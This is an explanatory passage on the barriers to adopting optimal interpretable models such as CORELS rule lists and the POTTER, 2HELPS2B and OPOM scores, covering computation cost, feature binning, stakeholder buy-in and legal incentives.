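Well-documented deployments in industry and government are still scarce in 2025 and 2026. Companies have little reason to publish the models they use, so there may be more deployments than the literature shows.

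### What has slowed adoption

The computation required explains only part of the slow uptake. CORELS could prove a short rule list optimal for the Florida data within minutes. But the computation required rules out exact training for trees as large as POTTER's, and Vidal and Ferry still list scalability as an important challenge in 2026.

A less visible problem is that numbers must be turned into yes/no features. The original Florida data had three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Angelino and colleagues divided the younger people more finely before running CORELS. With the original groups, the solver could not have found a rule for men aged 18 to 20 and would have certified a different rule list as optimal. Choosing the groups well requires knowledge of the subject.

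Adoption also depends on who has to agree. A neurologist can start using 2HELPS2B without changing anyone else's work, and the score resembles the points systems that doctors already know. POTTER required an app, and *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* notes that POTTER is not connected to hospitals' electronic records, so somebody has to enter the answers by hand. OPOM needed a change in national policy, and a gain in AUC of 0.03 or 0.04 may not persuade a committee to replace a formula that every transplant centre understands.

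The law has given developers less reason to use these methods than some expected. Angelino and colleagues believed that European rules on a "right to an explanation" would require interpretable predictions, but lawyers have disputed that reading. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, but they can extract those reasons from a model too complex for applicants to read. A lender that already has such a model therefore has little legal incentive to replace it with an optimal tree.
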